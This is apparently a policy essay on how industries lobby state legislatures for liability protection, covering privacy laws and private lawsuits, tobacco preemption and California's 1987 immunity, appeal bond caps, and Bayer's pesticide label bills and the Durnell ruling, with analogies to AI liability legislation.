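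Vermont shows how hard it has been to pass a privacy law that allows private lawsuits. In 2024 its legislature passed a bill with a limited private right of action, but Governor Phil Scott vetoed it and legislators failed to override him. In June 2026 Scott signed a privacy law that only the attorney general can enforce. Consumer advocates called the law a win for large technology companies, as Hughes (2026) reported in *Vermont governor signs privacy law after vetoing legislature's attempt last year*.

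Massachusetts could become an exception. Its House voted 146–0 in June 2026 for a bill that allows some private lawsuits, according to WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026). House Speaker Ron Mariano's *House Passes Landmark Data Privacy Legislation with Strong Consumer Protections* says consumers could sue the companies that hold the most data. In *Voters rejected Big Tech's agenda. MA lawmakers should too*, published after the November midterms, the ACLU of Massachusetts was still asking legislators to finish the bill and keep the right to sue in it.

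### Illinois's biometric lawsuits

In 2008, years before technology companies had a preferred bill, Illinois passed a privacy law that allows private lawsuits. The Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under the act, Google $100 million and TikTok $92 million, according to Recording Law's *Data Privacy Laws by State*. A jury also awarded $228 million against BNSF Railway, but the judge threw out the amount and the company settled for $75 million.

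The potential damages became much larger in 2023, when the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in *Cothron v. White Castle* that every scan could be a separate violation. If 1,000 employees clock in and out with a fingerprint for 250 days, and their employer negligently failed to get their consent, the 500,000 scans could lead to damages of as much as $500 million. The court noted that judges could award less, and suggested that the legislature reconsider the law.

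In May 2024 the legislature passed an amendment, which the governor signed that August. Under the amended act, a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person in the same way owes damages only once. Employees kept the right to sue, but the employer in the example would now owe at most $1 million.

Texas has a similar law that only its attorney general can enforce. Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled a case under it for $1.4 billion in 2024, more than the Facebook, Google and TikTok settlements in Illinois combined. Attorney general enforcement can therefore be very expensive for a company, but in Texas it came years later than the private lawsuits in Illinois. Texas passed its law in 2009 and did not sue anyone under it until 2022, after Facebook had already agreed to an Illinois settlement that paid the people whose faces it had scanned.

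### Do uniform rules require a ban on private lawsuits?

Supporters of the Virginia approach worry about companies paying to fight weak cases. For this reason, *State of Privacy*, from the Washington, D.C., technology policy think tank ITIF, recommends that privacy laws not allow private lawsuits. It also recommends guaranteeing companies a chance to correct violations before they are punished. The White Castle ruling makes the worry easy to understand, since $500 million is far out of proportion to the harm a fingerprint clock usually does.

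Illinois solved the problem of excessive damages by changing how it calculates them, and it still allows private lawsuits. Other states could require plaintiffs to prove an injury, as Washington and Oregon do in their chatbot legislation, or let them seek only court orders and not damages, as Hansen proposed. TechNet still opposed Hansen's bill, so excessive damages cannot be its only objection.

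The argument for uniformity is stronger, but it supports matching duties more than a ban on lawsuits. Byte Back found that most of the 24 laws share a structure and a basic set of consumer rights, which lets a company build one compliance program for most of the country. The laws could share those features and still let people sue. Private lawsuits would produce some conflicting rulings, but 24 attorneys general can also interpret the same words differently. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a consumer advocacy group, argues in *The Tech Industry Playbook To Pass Weak, Ineffectual State 'Privacy' Laws* (2025) that technology companies created the patchwork they complain about by promoting weak bills. EPIC wrote its own model bill, the *State Data Privacy Act*, as a stronger version of Connecticut's law because legislators already know that text.

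Carlyle defends the original bill as a baseline that later legislators could improve, and blames its failure on trial lawyers who insisted on private lawsuits. Other states' experience partly supports the baseline argument. Nine states amended their privacy laws in 2025, and some states have added rules for automated decisions to theirs, while Washington has no comparable law to build on. But after eight years of state privacy laws, the only right to sue under any of them is still California's narrow exception.

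Whether attorneys general can enforce these laws alone depends largely on their budgets. Bill Block of the American Civil Liberties Union testified in 2021 that Washington's bill would fully fund one attorney and assumed three investigations a year, none leading to a prosecution. Fines in most states range from $5,000 to $10,000 per violation, and many laws give companies 30 to 60 days to fix a problem first. Regulators have recently become more active, and Mack's *The Shift from Lawmaking to Enforcement* describes states coordinating their cases.

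Companies still face private lawsuits over privacy, even though the new laws don't allow people to sue under them. JD Supra's *A New Era of Comprehensive Privacy Laws* reports a surge in cases over online tracking, in which plaintiffs rely on older statutes and on claims such as invasion of privacy.

These older claims matter for Lehane's comparison because someone physically injured by an AI system can sue for negligence without any new statute. But if a company sells a person's data after they opt out, that person may struggle to show an injury that tort law recognizes, so the privacy statute may be their only realistic basis for a lawsuit. The lack of a private right of action therefore hurts victims less under the frontier AI laws than under the privacy laws. Chatbot bills with the same enforcement clause fall in between, because negligence is harder to prove in those cases.

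### Why Congress has not passed a privacy law

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act cleared a House committee in 2022 with support from both parties. It would have overridden most state privacy laws and, after a delay, let people sue in limited circumstances. California Democrats, including House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, objected that it would weaken their state's protections, and the full House never voted on it. A second federal bill, the American Privacy Rights Act, was proposed in 2024 and died in committee.

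Zeng and colleagues attribute both failures to disputes over enforcement, preemption and the scope of people's rights. *Big Tech is Trying to Burn Privacy to the Ground* (Snow, 2024) treats preemption as the crucial issue. Preemption and enforcement are hard to separate, because a bill that gives companies one national rule can lose the support of states with stricter laws, while a bill that adds private lawsuits to win over consumer advocates can lose the companies. Members of the same party also disagree. In 2021, two Democrats from Washington State had rival federal bills. Senator Maria Cantwell's allowed consumers to sue for punitive damages, while Representative Suzan DelBene's gave them no right to sue.

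By June 2026, when Byte Back made its count, states had passed similar privacy laws, but Congress still had not passed a comprehensive one. Byte Back says the similarity among state laws could give Congress a foundation for a federal law, and Lehane hopes the same will happen with AI. But matching state laws may have made a federal privacy law less likely, because companies that can already comply with one set of rules in most states have less reason to accept private lawsuits in exchange for preemption.

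## Tobacco companies in state legislatures

Cigarette makers went to state legislatures because cities had begun restricting smoking, whereas technology companies went to them on privacy because Congress had not acted. Starting in the 1980s, cigarette makers asked the legislatures to stop cities from imposing these restrictions, and they also sought protection from smokers' lawsuits. Many of their internal documents are now public, so the evidence of their motives is much better than for any AI company.

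### Why cigarette makers preferred legislatures to city councils

Tobacco companies sought state laws mainly because there were too many cities to lobby individually, and one state law could set the rules for every city in the state. In 1990 Walker Merryman of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, said that the country had 95,000 local governments, while the industry had "a finite amount of resources." Thomas Lauria, also of the institute, said in 1994 that the industry could no longer send people to challenge every local proposal.

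The industry also had less influence in city halls. "We could never win at the local level," Victor Crawford, a former Tobacco Institute lobbyist, said in 1995. In a 1994 internal document, Tina Walls of Philip Morris compared anti-smoking groups to Pac-Man because they tried to gobble up one community at a time. Walls thought a small group could have more effect on a town than on a larger jurisdiction, and recommended statewide preemption.

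Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, which campaigns against smoking, chose these statements for *The Tobacco Industry on Why it Needs Preemption* (2017). But they come from several companies, in both private memos and newspaper interviews, and they largely agree.

Crawford also said that the industry would have preferred to move the issue to the federal level, with state laws as its second choice. Lehane has described OpenAI's preferences in much the same way, and in both cases the companies wanted fewer lawmakers to decide.

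The tobacco industry argued publicly, usually through other organizations, that business owners should set their own smoking rules and that restaurants in different towns needed a "level playing field," according to *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* (Mowery, Babb and colleagues, 2012). Ellen Merlo of Philip Morris wrote privately in 1994 that people who couldn't smoke at work, in shops or in restaurants would smoke less, and that cigarette sales would fall faster.

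Bar owners could reasonably worry about losing smokers to a bar across the city line. A strict statewide rule would also have treated all bars equally, but many of the state laws instead combined preemption with weak restrictions and many exemptions.

Preemption bills often appeared soon after the first city in a state had adopted or considered a smoking ordinance. That timing fits the idea that companies back a mild law to head off a harsher one. Merlo's *California Initiative*, a January 1994 Philip Morris memo, described a plan to seek statewide preemption in California by combining a "flurry of legislative activity" with a lawsuit against San Francisco and a ballot initiative.

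### What happened where states overrode cities

Michigan had blocked local smoking rules for restaurants by 1983, and the number of similar state laws rose sharply in the 1990s. Mowery and colleagues counted 18 states that preempted local rules for government offices, private workplaces or restaurants at the end of 2001. Delaware became the first to repeal such a law in 2002. Eight other states followed over the next decade, though North Carolina restored only part of its cities' power. A few states meanwhile adopted new preemption laws, and 12 states had them at the end of 2011.

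*State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (Chakraborty, Berman and colleagues, 2025) identified 18 states that preempted local tobacco rules for indoor workplaces at some point between 1999 and 2021, including 11 that did so for the whole period. If we also count laws on tobacco sales and age limits, 31 states preempted some kind of local tobacco rule in 2023, the same number as in 2018. The federal government's target is zero, according to the Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion.

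In the other seven states, Chakraborty and colleagues could compare what cities and counties did while the state preempted them with what they did afterward:

| State | Preemption, within 1999–2021 | Localities that passed workplace smoking laws during preemption | After repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 1999–2005 | 2 | 27 |
| Louisiana | 1999–2006 | 0 | 21 |
| Iowa | 1999–2008 | 0 | 2 |
| Montana | 2005–2009 | 0 | 2 |
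| New Jersey | 1999–2006 | 3 | 1 |
| Nevada | 1999–2006 | 0 | 0 |
| Rhode Island | 2005–2006 | 0 | 0 |

Repealing preemption led to a burst of local smoking laws in Illinois and Louisiana but not in the other five states. One likely reason is that some states ended preemption as part of a statewide smoking ban, which left cities with less to regulate. By March 2026, 28 states had smoke-free laws covering workplaces, restaurants and bars, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

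Cities also found ways around preemption. California's 1994 workplace law had 16 loopholes, such as outdoor dining areas and taxi stands, and by 2018 local governments had closed an average of six of them. Wealthier and more urban places closed the most.

Preemption's effect on people's health is harder to measure. Mowery and colleagues compared states in 2001, when none had a comprehensive smoking ban. States with preemption had an average of 35 local smoking ordinances, compared with 81 elsewhere, but the numbers varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. Indoor workers in states with preemption were also less likely to have a smoke-free workplace, a result just short of significance after adjusting for tobacco taxes, region and other factors. The clearest difference was that smokers in those states were less likely to support smoke-free rules, perhaps because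 they had never lived under such rules or heard a town debate them.

A study in Oregon is more convincing because it compared towns within one state. Oregon's preemption law let existing strict ordinances stand but stopped other towns from adopting their own. Nonsmoking restaurant and bar workers in the towns without strict ordinances had higher levels of a carcinogen found only in tobacco than those in the towns with them. Any other differences between the towns are unlikely to explain much of the gap, because nonsmokers absorb the chemical from other people's smoke.

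Research, some of it by the tobacco industry, has found that smoke-free rules help people quit and lead those who don't quit to smoke less. By delaying these rules, preemption probably kept some people smoking. The number can't be estimated from the studies by Mowery's group and Chakraborty's, because neither measured how many people smoked.

### California's napkin deal

The tobacco industry won its broadest protection from lawsuits in California in 1987, as part of a deal mostly about other issues. Business groups, doctors and insurers wanted to limit injury lawsuits and lawyers' fees, while trial lawyers and consumer groups wanted to regulate insurance companies. Each side threatened to put its demands on the ballot. To avoid an expensive campaign, lobbyists negotiated in private and at one point wrote the terms on a restaurant napkin.

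The Los Angeles Times' *Lobbyists, Lawyers Cut Deal on Injury Liability* (1987) puts insurers, major business groups and doctors on one side of the negotiations and the California Trial Lawyers Association on the other. It does not list tobacco companies among the negotiators, but the manufacturers' association had hired the chairman of the state Republican Party and the governor's former chief of staff. *Napkin Deal*, an article on the corporate-influence wiki SourceWatch, says that tobacco lobbyists joined the dinner hosted by Assembly Speaker Willie Brown, and that Brown received $125,900 from the tobacco industry by the end of the 1988 election cycle.

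Every group in the negotiations got something. Manufacturers got immunity for certain dangerous products, and plaintiffs would need stronger proof to win punitive damages. Doctors kept their existing limits on malpractice suits. Trial lawyers could collect 15% instead of 10% of the part of a malpractice award above $600,000. Both sides also promised, outside the bill, not to pursue initiatives or legislation against each other for five years.

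Legislators added the deal to a bill on September 11, the last day of the session, after a hastily called hearing. The Assembly passed it 60–10 and the Senate 24–1. Harry Snyder of Consumers Union complained that the victims "weren't in the room when the deal was cut." Senator Bill Lockyer, who took part in the talks, answered that holding them in public would only have led negotiators to take extreme positions.

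California's tobacco provision passed because it was a small part of a package that several powerful groups needed, and because the package came too late for anyone to examine it. The legislature had a large staff and usually required 30 days' notice and public hearings for a bill this complex, so this history doesn't fit the idea that busy legislators pass whatever text a company gives them.

Under the law, a manufacturer or seller was not liable if its product was "inherently unsafe," ordinary consumers knew this, and it was a common product for personal consumption. The law listed five examples: sugar, castor oil, alcohol, tobacco and butter. The reasoning came from an influential summary of tort law, under which a seller does no wrong by supplying a pure product whose dangers everyone knows. People could still sue if a cigarette had a manufacturing defect or the company had broken an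 express promise about it.

A California appeals court decided in 1989 that state law gave tobacco companies "nearly complete" immunity. In *Naegele v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2002), a smoker alleged that the companies had deceived the public about addiction. The California Supreme Court held that the law barred this claim for the years it was in force, because it covered "any action for injury or death caused by a product," whether the plaintiff called it negligence or fraud. The smoker could still sue over the alleged use of ammonia to control nicotine delivery, because the danger from an additive was not inherent in tobacco.

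### The states turn on the industry

In 1994 a handful of state attorneys general began suing tobacco companies to recover what their states had spent on treating sick smokers. These suits avoided the companies' usual defense, which was to argue to juries that smokers were to blame for choosing to smoke. The states had made no such choice but had still paid the medical bills.

California's immunity law was an obstacle to a suit of this kind. In 1997 the legislature declared that public agencies could sue despite the law, and later that year it ended the immunity for tobacco manufacturers as of January 1, 1998. Shops and distributors kept theirs. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Votes to End Tobacco Liability Shield* reported that new information about nicotine addiction and the companies' tactics had made the exemption the most controversial part of the 1987 package. Lockyer's name was on the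 1987 act, but by 2002 he was California's attorney general and argued in court on behalf of smokers.

The largest tobacco companies settled with the states in 1998. Under the Master Settlement Agreement, they agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years to 52 states and territories, which gave up future claims against them (Bond Case Briefs, *Tobacco Bonds Are on Fire, Defying the Odds*, 2024). The companies also accepted limits on advertising and marketing. By 2021 the states had collected more than $126 billion (Hering, *Tobacco*, National Association of Attorneys General, 2021).

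The settlement also gave the states a financial interest in the companies they had sued. The payments depend on cigarette sales, and investors buy bonds backed by those payments, so a Philip Morris bankruptcy would have hurt state budgets. At least 30 states passed nearly identical laws, based on model legislation, that made cigarette companies outside the settlement pay into escrow accounts to cover future damage awards. Claims Journal (2006) reported that three small manufacturers challenged these laws as a violation of antitrust law.

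A settlement with the state can also affect people who never agreed to it. Georgia's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the state's tobacco settlement barred an individual smoker's claim for punitive damages, while Florida's Supreme Court rejected the same argument that year. If OpenAI settles with the attorneys general who sued it in October 2026, the wording of the release could also affect injured users' claims.

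### What the repeal could not undo

California's immunity lasted ten years, but it affected lawsuits long after the repeal. Betty Jean Myers smoked from 1956 to 1997 and learned in April 1998, three months after the immunity ended, that she had lung cancer. In *Myers v. Philip Morris Cos.* (2002), the companies argued before the California Supreme Court that the old law still protected them completely, while Myers argued that the repeal had removed all of that protection.

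The court held that the companies remained immune for what they had done from 1988 through 1997, no matter when a smoker got sick. Supplying ordinary cigarettes had been lawful in those years, and the legislature had not clearly said that the repeal applied to past conduct. Even if it had, the court suggested, making companies pay for conduct that was lawful at the time might violate the Constitution. The companies lost their protection for the years before 1988, because they couldn't have relied on an immunity that did not yet exist.

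This left smokers like Myers, who had bought most of their cigarettes before 1988, with much of their case. But a younger person who started smoking in January 1988, at 16, quit in December 1997 and got lung cancer in 2030 would have no claim over ordinary cigarettes, even though the immunity had ended 32 years before the diagnosis.

Older smokers instead had to show which cigarettes had made them sick. One federal court ruled against a dead smoker's family because there was too little evidence that smoking before 1988 or after 1997 had caused the illness, according to California Healthline's *Federal Court Rules Tobacco Companies Not Liable For California Smoker's Death*. Juries also had to disregard the companies' conduct during the protected years. Leslie Whiteley won $21.7 million in 2000, but an appeals court threw out the award in 2004 because the trial judge had not given jurors that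 instruction, the Los Angeles Times' *Award for Smoker Is Overturned* (2004) reported. Whiteley had died by then. Her family later won $2.85 million, which an appeals court upheld, according to Landman's *Philip Morris, RJR Lose Appeal, Must Pay $2.85 Million*.

The immunity doesn't explain all of that difference. The 2004 court also found too little evidence for one of the jury's other findings, and a second jury can value a case differently. Whiteley's appellate lawyer said almost nothing relevant had happened in the protected decade. Because of the immunity, the family still lost a verdict and spent years in further litigation.

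If Illinois had passed SB 3444 and repealed it ten years later, its courts might have taken the same approach. A developer that carelessly released a model in the ninth year could then have kept its immunity for a disaster the model caused in the twelfth. The problem would probably be smaller than it was with tobacco, because companies replace their models every few months, while lung cancer can take decades to appear. But a model whose weights are public can stay in use long after its developer has replaced it. A legislature that wants to limit this effect would do better to set an end date for the immunity, and to say which later harms it covers, in the original law, because it may be too late to do so after a repeal.

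### Appeal bonds and the Engle verdict

By 2000 tobacco companies had begun to worry that they might lose a case so large that they couldn't afford to appeal. A plaintiff who wins at trial can normally start seizing the defendant's assets within weeks. To prevent this during an appeal, the defendant posts an appeal bond, which guarantees payment if the verdict stands. State courts often required a bond for the full judgment plus costs and interest.

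Appeal bond requirements give plaintiffs a great deal of leverage after a huge verdict. *A Cap on the Defendant's Appeal Bond* (Rendleman, 2006) describes a Mississippi case in which a jury ordered the funeral home chain Loewen to pay $500 million. The plaintiff's lawyer said that Loewen had ten days to post a $625 million bond or lose its assets. Loewen settled for about $175 million. A cap on the bond would have let it appeal before negotiating.

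In July 2000, the jury in *Engle*, a class action by Florida smokers against the major cigarette makers, awarded $145 billion in punitive damages. Without a cap, the companies would have needed an appeal bond of $164 billion, which no bonding company would have issued. But Florida had just limited bonds to $100 million or 10% of a company's net worth, whichever was less. Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds each posted $100 million within a day of the judge upholding the award, according to California Healthline's *Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds File Bond Appeals*.

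Rendleman describes the caps in tobacco-growing states as a reaction to this verdict, but some legislatures acted before it. FindLaw's *Money for Nothing* points out that Florida passed its cap about a month earlier. North Carolina's governor had called a special session that spring, and legislators approved a cap by votes of 48–2 and 115–1. They also passed a resolution urging the companies to show their gratitude by buying more North Carolina tobacco.

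Florida's law alone would not have protected Philip Morris's property in other states. The Constitution lets a plaintiff collect a judgment from one state in another, so the *Engle* smokers might have tried to seize the company's property in Virginia, including its huge cigarette factory in Richmond. Virginia therefore passed its own cap as emergency legislation, limiting bonds for punitive damages to $25 million. Unlike an ordinary liability shield, a bond cap can protect a company's assets in the state from verdicts elsewhere.

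The American Legislative Exchange Council then wrote a model bill, and by 2006 more than half the states had some kind of appeal bond cap. The total later reached 41, according to *The Applicability of State Appeal Bond Caps*, a law review comment. Several states gave the protection only to companies in the Master Settlement Agreement. In California, for example, those companies never had to post more than $150 million, while other defendants had to post at least 150% of the judgment.

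States gave special protection to tobacco companies they had just sued, partly because the companies owed them settlement payments. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes, and the company said that the $12 billion bond required to appeal would bankrupt it. State attorneys general filed a brief supporting the company because they feared losing a $2.6 billion settlement payment due that April, according to California Healthline's *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris’ Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision*. Health groups opposed a bill to cap the company's bond, calling it special interest legislation in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Health Groups Urge Illinois General Assembly To Reject Bill* (2003).

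The companies had a good argument for these caps on appeal bonds. Florida's courts eventually threw out the $145 billion award, though they let individual smokers sue and rely on some of the jury's findings. The Illinois Supreme Court reversed the $10.1 billion judgment. If Philip Morris had been unable to appeal, it would have gone bankrupt or paid a large settlement over judgments that higher courts rejected.

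A cap on appeal bonds can hurt plaintiffs whose verdicts are upheld, if the company runs out of money before they can collect. Most of the laws require a full bond if a company is hiding or giving away its assets, but that doesn't protect plaintiffs when a company simply fails. Rendleman would cap only the part of the bond that covers punitive damages and let judges reduce the rest for good cause. That would have allowed the *Engle* appeal while securing the money meant to compensate people for their injuries.

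In 2004 Virginia extended its $25 million limit on appeal bonds to all civil judgments for damages. Arkansas, Colorado, Georgia, Michigan, South Dakota, Tennessee and Wisconsin also passed caps that covered more than punitive damages. These laws are not restricted to tobacco companies. Under Virginia's 2004 law, an AI developer that lost a $2 billion verdict could keep the plaintiffs from collecting during its appeal by posting a $25 million bond, a little over 1% of what it owed.

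## Pesticide makers and state laws on warning labels

Since 2024 Bayer and its allies have asked state legislatures for a narrower protection than the immunity California once gave cigarette makers. Under their bills, a federally approved pesticide label would satisfy the maker's duty to warn under state law. Two states passed such bills in 2025, but many more rejected them. In June 2026 the Supreme Court gave pesticide makers most of the same protection nationwide.

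### Roundup's label and the lawsuits over it

Monsanto, a Missouri company, began selling the weedkiller Roundup in 1974, and Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018. The lawsuits are about Roundup's active ingredient, glyphosate, which the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified as "probably carcinogenic" in 2015. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has repeatedly concluded since 1991 that glyphosate is not likely to cause cancer. Regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union agree, according to the US Supreme Court in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026).

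The EPA's opinion matters in court because the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act governs pesticide labels. A company can't sell a pesticide until the EPA registers it and approves its label. States can restrict or ban the product, but they can't impose labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The EPA never required a cancer warning on Roundup.

People with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, sued under state law anyway, arguing that Monsanto should have warned them. Monsanto replied that a verdict against it would amount to a state labeling requirement, which the federal statute forbids. Nearly every court that considered this argument before 2026 rejected it.

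By mid-October 2025, Bayer faced about 65,000 open claims, and another 132,000 had been settled or did not qualify, according to OFI Magazine's *Bayer sets aside another €1bn (US$1.15bn) for US glyphosate lawsuits*. Very few claims reached a jury. AgTechNavigator's *Bayer's Q3 results* (2025) reported 28 trials, 17 of which had outcomes the company considered favorable. Awards in the cases it lost varied widely. A Missouri jury awarded $1.25 million to John Durnell, who had used Roundup for about 20 years, while a Georgia jury awarded $2.1 billion.

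Bayer paid about $11 billion to settle roughly 100,000 claims, an average of $110,000 each (Axios, *Pesticide liability fight shifts to Congress, Supreme Court*, 2026). In November 2026 a Missouri judge approved a further settlement of up to $7.25 billion, which Bayer will pay over a period of up to 21 years. The settlement also covers people who used Roundup before February 2026 and get lymphoma later (Lieb, *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer over claims Roundup weed killer*, 2026). Someone with long exposure at work who gets an aggressive lymphoma before age 60 could receive $165,000 on average, while someone diagnosed at 78 or older would get an average of $10,000.

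Gerson Smoger, an attorney who objected to the deal, said it bound future patients to its terms for decades, ruled out punitive damages, and left the product on the market. The judge thought the payments were fair and that Bayer might file for bankruptcy without the settlement.

The lawsuits also led Bayer to take glyphosate out of the Roundup it makes for home use, because many of the claims came from people who had used it on lawns and gardens. The EPA had not required the change. If glyphosate causes cancer, juries corrected a mistake by the EPA, but otherwise they cost Bayer billions of dollars without making anyone safer.

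### What the label bills would do

The Georgia General Assembly's *SB 144* (2025) applies to any pesticide registered with the state's agriculture commissioner or the EPA. If the product has an EPA-approved label, or one consistent with the EPA's latest assessment of the product's health risks, the manufacturer can't be liable under Georgia law for failing to warn of risks not on the label. The law took effect in January 2026, according to Jones Day's *Georgia Limits Liability for Pesticide Manufacturers* (2025). North Dakota passed the first such law a few weeks before Georgia passed its own. Kiowa County Press' *North Dakota's pesticide protection law* reports that the state treats an EPA-approved label as a sufficient warning about a pesticide's hazards.

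Neither law stops people from suing on other grounds. A farmer could still argue that a company designed its weedkiller badly or made it carelessly. But failure to warn had been the most successful claim against Monsanto, so losing it would weaken most plaintiffs' cases.

Similar bills in other states varied in scope. The National Agricultural Law Center's *2026 update on state pesticide liability limitation bills* (2026) compared six of them. Missouri's covered only cancer warnings. Tennessee's went furthest, protecting both manufacturers and sellers from any civil suit related to a pesticide's labeling. That could have blocked even suits unrelated to human health, such as one by a farmer whose crops were stunted because the label didn't mention that the product was unsuitable for a certain soil.

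Georgia's law does not protect a manufacturer if the EPA determines that the company knowingly withheld or misrepresented important safety information to get or keep its registration, according to the consulting firm Exponent (2025). Bills in Florida, Kentucky and Tennessee had nearly the same exception.

The exception is weaker than it looks because the EPA has to make the finding. Suppose a farmer's lawyer obtains an internal study in which a pesticide caused tumors in rats, along with an email telling staff not to send it to the EPA. In an ordinary failure-to-warn case, the lawyer would show both to the jury. Under Georgia's law, the lawyer would first have to persuade the EPA to investigate and rule against the company, which the exception doesn't require the agency to do.

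### The Modern Ag Alliance

The Modern Ag Alliance led the campaign for these bills. CSG Midwest's *Legislative proposals and a new law in North Dakota seek changes* (2025) describes it as a coalition of farm producers' associations and agricultural manufacturers. Axios reports that Bayer backed the national campaign, which reached about a dozen states in 2025.

The alliance presented the bills mainly as a way to protect farmers. In written testimony to North Dakota legislators, its executive director, Burns-Thompson (2025), warned that without herbicides crop yields would fall and production costs for the state's farmers could more than double. The warning had some basis, because the cost of the lawsuits had led Bayer to consider withdrawing Roundup from US farm markets. But withdrawing it would have been Bayer's decision, and no state or court had banned the product.

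After North Dakota's governor signed the bill, Burns-Thompson told the farm news site AGDAILY that it "sets the standard for states across America." The alliance clearly wanted other states to copy the law. It planned to continue state by state in 2026, according to Brownfield Ag News' *Modern Ag Alliance targeting state-level pesticide actions in 2026*.

### Why the bills failed in farm states

Most other states did not follow. Between 2024 and 2026 bills to reduce pesticide companies' liability failed in 11 states, among them Louisiana, Mississippi, Montana and North Carolina, according to the MOST Policy Initiative, a Missouri science policy group. Two opponents of the bills kept track of how they ended, in PesticideInfo's *We can stop liability shields for pesticide companies* and Beyond Pesticides' *Bills to track 2026* (2026). Five of the failures show how differently it happened:

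| State | What happened |
|---|---|
| Florida | Sponsors withdrew the proposal in 2025; new bills followed for 2026 |
| Iowa | Did not pass both chambers in 2025 |
| Kansas | Passed the House in January 2026, then died in committee in March |
| Missouri | Failed in 2024 and 2025; legislators tried again in 2026 |
| Wyoming | Died in committee in 2025; the Senate declined to take up a new bill in 2026 |

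Republicans controlled the legislature in all five states, so some of them must have voted against the bills or declined to bring them to a vote. It is less clear which outside groups persuaded those Republicans. Environmental groups campaigned against the bills, but they rarely decide the outcome of legislation in Wyoming or Kansas.

One likely reason is that farmers were on both sides. Many of the plaintiffs live in farm states, according to Axios, so the people whose access to Roundup the alliance wanted to protect were often the same people who would lose a claim if they got sick. Some people on the right also oppose glyphosate. Activists in the Make America Healthy Again movement want limits on its use in farming. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., now President Trump's health secretary, helped represent the plaintiff in the first Roundup case to end in a verdict against Monsanto, as law professor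 Michael Herz recounts in The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026).

PesticideInfo offers another explanation, that the bills passed in North Dakota and Georgia before opponents had time to organize. Events in Kansas partly support this. After the original bill stalled there, legislators added its text on March 17, three days before a deadline, to a bill on food additives in school meals. Opponents were watching by then, and that attempt also failed.

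These results count against the idea that companies succeed wherever legislators have little time and few staff. The bill passed in North Dakota but failed in Montana, though both legislatures meet only every other year. By contrast, 24 states have passed data privacy laws that mostly follow one text. Unlike the label bills, which only took rights away, the privacy laws gave people new ones. People couldn't sue over those rights, but a legislator could still vote for the laws as a consumer protection.

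### Congress, the EPA and the Supreme Court

Bayer also sought federal legislation. In February 2026, while at least six state legislatures were considering label bills, a House committee released a draft farm bill with a section called "Uniformity of Pesticide Labeling Requirements." The section would have barred states and courts from requiring any wording that the EPA had not approved, and from holding a company liable for omitting it. The National Agricultural Law Center reported that several members of Congress considered the section a "poison pill."

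Four days after the committee released its draft, Bayer announced the $7.25 billion settlement. Its *Monsanto announces Roundup™ class settlement agreement to resolve current and future claims* (2026) calls the settlement and a pending Supreme Court case "mutually reinforcing" parts of a "multi-pronged strategy." Another possibility was an EPA rule overriding state labeling requirements, which 11 state attorneys general had petitioned for in 2024.

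It made sense for Bayer to pursue state laws, an act of Congress and a Supreme Court ruling at the same time, because each could protect it if another failed. The Supreme Court had already turned down one Monsanto appeal on the same question. If Monsanto had lost the new case, the laws in North Dakota and Georgia would have survived, because a state can always narrow its own tort law. But those two states have only about 3.5% of the US population, and a win in Congress or at the Supreme Court would apply nationwide.

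The campaign fits the idea that companies go to the states because states make tort law. The bills changed only the rules for lawsuits, and the alliance kept promoting them while Congress considered the same protection. The campaign fits less well with the idea that companies turn to the states as a second choice once Congress is deadlocked, since Bayer was working on both Congress and the states at the same time.

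### What the Supreme Court decided

The Court ruled for Monsanto on June 25, 2026, by seven votes to two, and threw out Durnell's failure-to-warn verdict. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, reasoned that the EPA may register a pesticide only after finding that its label contains every warning needed to protect health, and that the manufacturer must then use the approved label until the agency approves or orders a change. He concluded that a jury that punishes the manufacturer for leaving out a cancer warning is demanding a label different from the one federal law requires.

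The statute's ban on extra state "requirements" does not mention lawsuits. But the Court had held in earlier cases that a duty under tort law counts as a requirement, and both sides accepted this. In 2008 it had also ruled, under a statute with nearly the same wording, that federal approval of a medical device blocks lawsuits that would hold the maker to a stricter safety standard than the regulator did.

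Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch. Federal law already forbids selling a pesticide whose label lacks a necessary warning, even if the EPA has registered it. Jackson argued that Missouri's tort law requires the same thing, so it adds nothing to the federal rule. She also relied on a clause that makes registration initial evidence of compliance but not a defense to a violation of the statute.

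The ruling leaves the North Dakota and Georgia laws in force but with little effect, because federal law now blocks most of the claims they were meant to block. They would matter again if Congress reversed the decision. Representatives Chellie Pingree, a Democrat, and Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a bill to do so immediately after the ruling, but Herz doesn't expect it to pass. Georgia's exception for companies that deceive the EPA probably has little effect now either, since a state can't revive a claim that federal law preempts. The majority relied instead on the EPA's power to seek civil and criminal penalties against companies that hide safety information.

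States also keep the power to ban a pesticide. A legislature that believes glyphosate causes cancer can therefore forbid the sale of Roundup, but it can't require a cancer warning on the label.

The Court decided only the failure-to-warn claim, and Herz thinks suits on other grounds can continue. They may be hard to win. In October 2026, in the first Roundup verdict after the ruling, a Missouri jury sided with Bayer on claims of defective design, negligence and fraud. That is only one case, and Bayer was already winning most of its trials. But the ruling strengthened Bayer's position with the plaintiffs whose settlement was still awaiting approval, because those who rejected the money now had a smaller chance of winning in court.

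### Should an approved label be a defense?

Bayer's main argument, in its *Post Durnell Argument Statements*, is that it is unfair for states to penalize the company for using the label that federal law demands. It also warns of a patchwork of 50 different labels. Burns-Thompson told CSG Midwest that a manufacturer can't simply add a precautionary statement to avoid lawsuits, because it needs a scientific justification for every part of the label.

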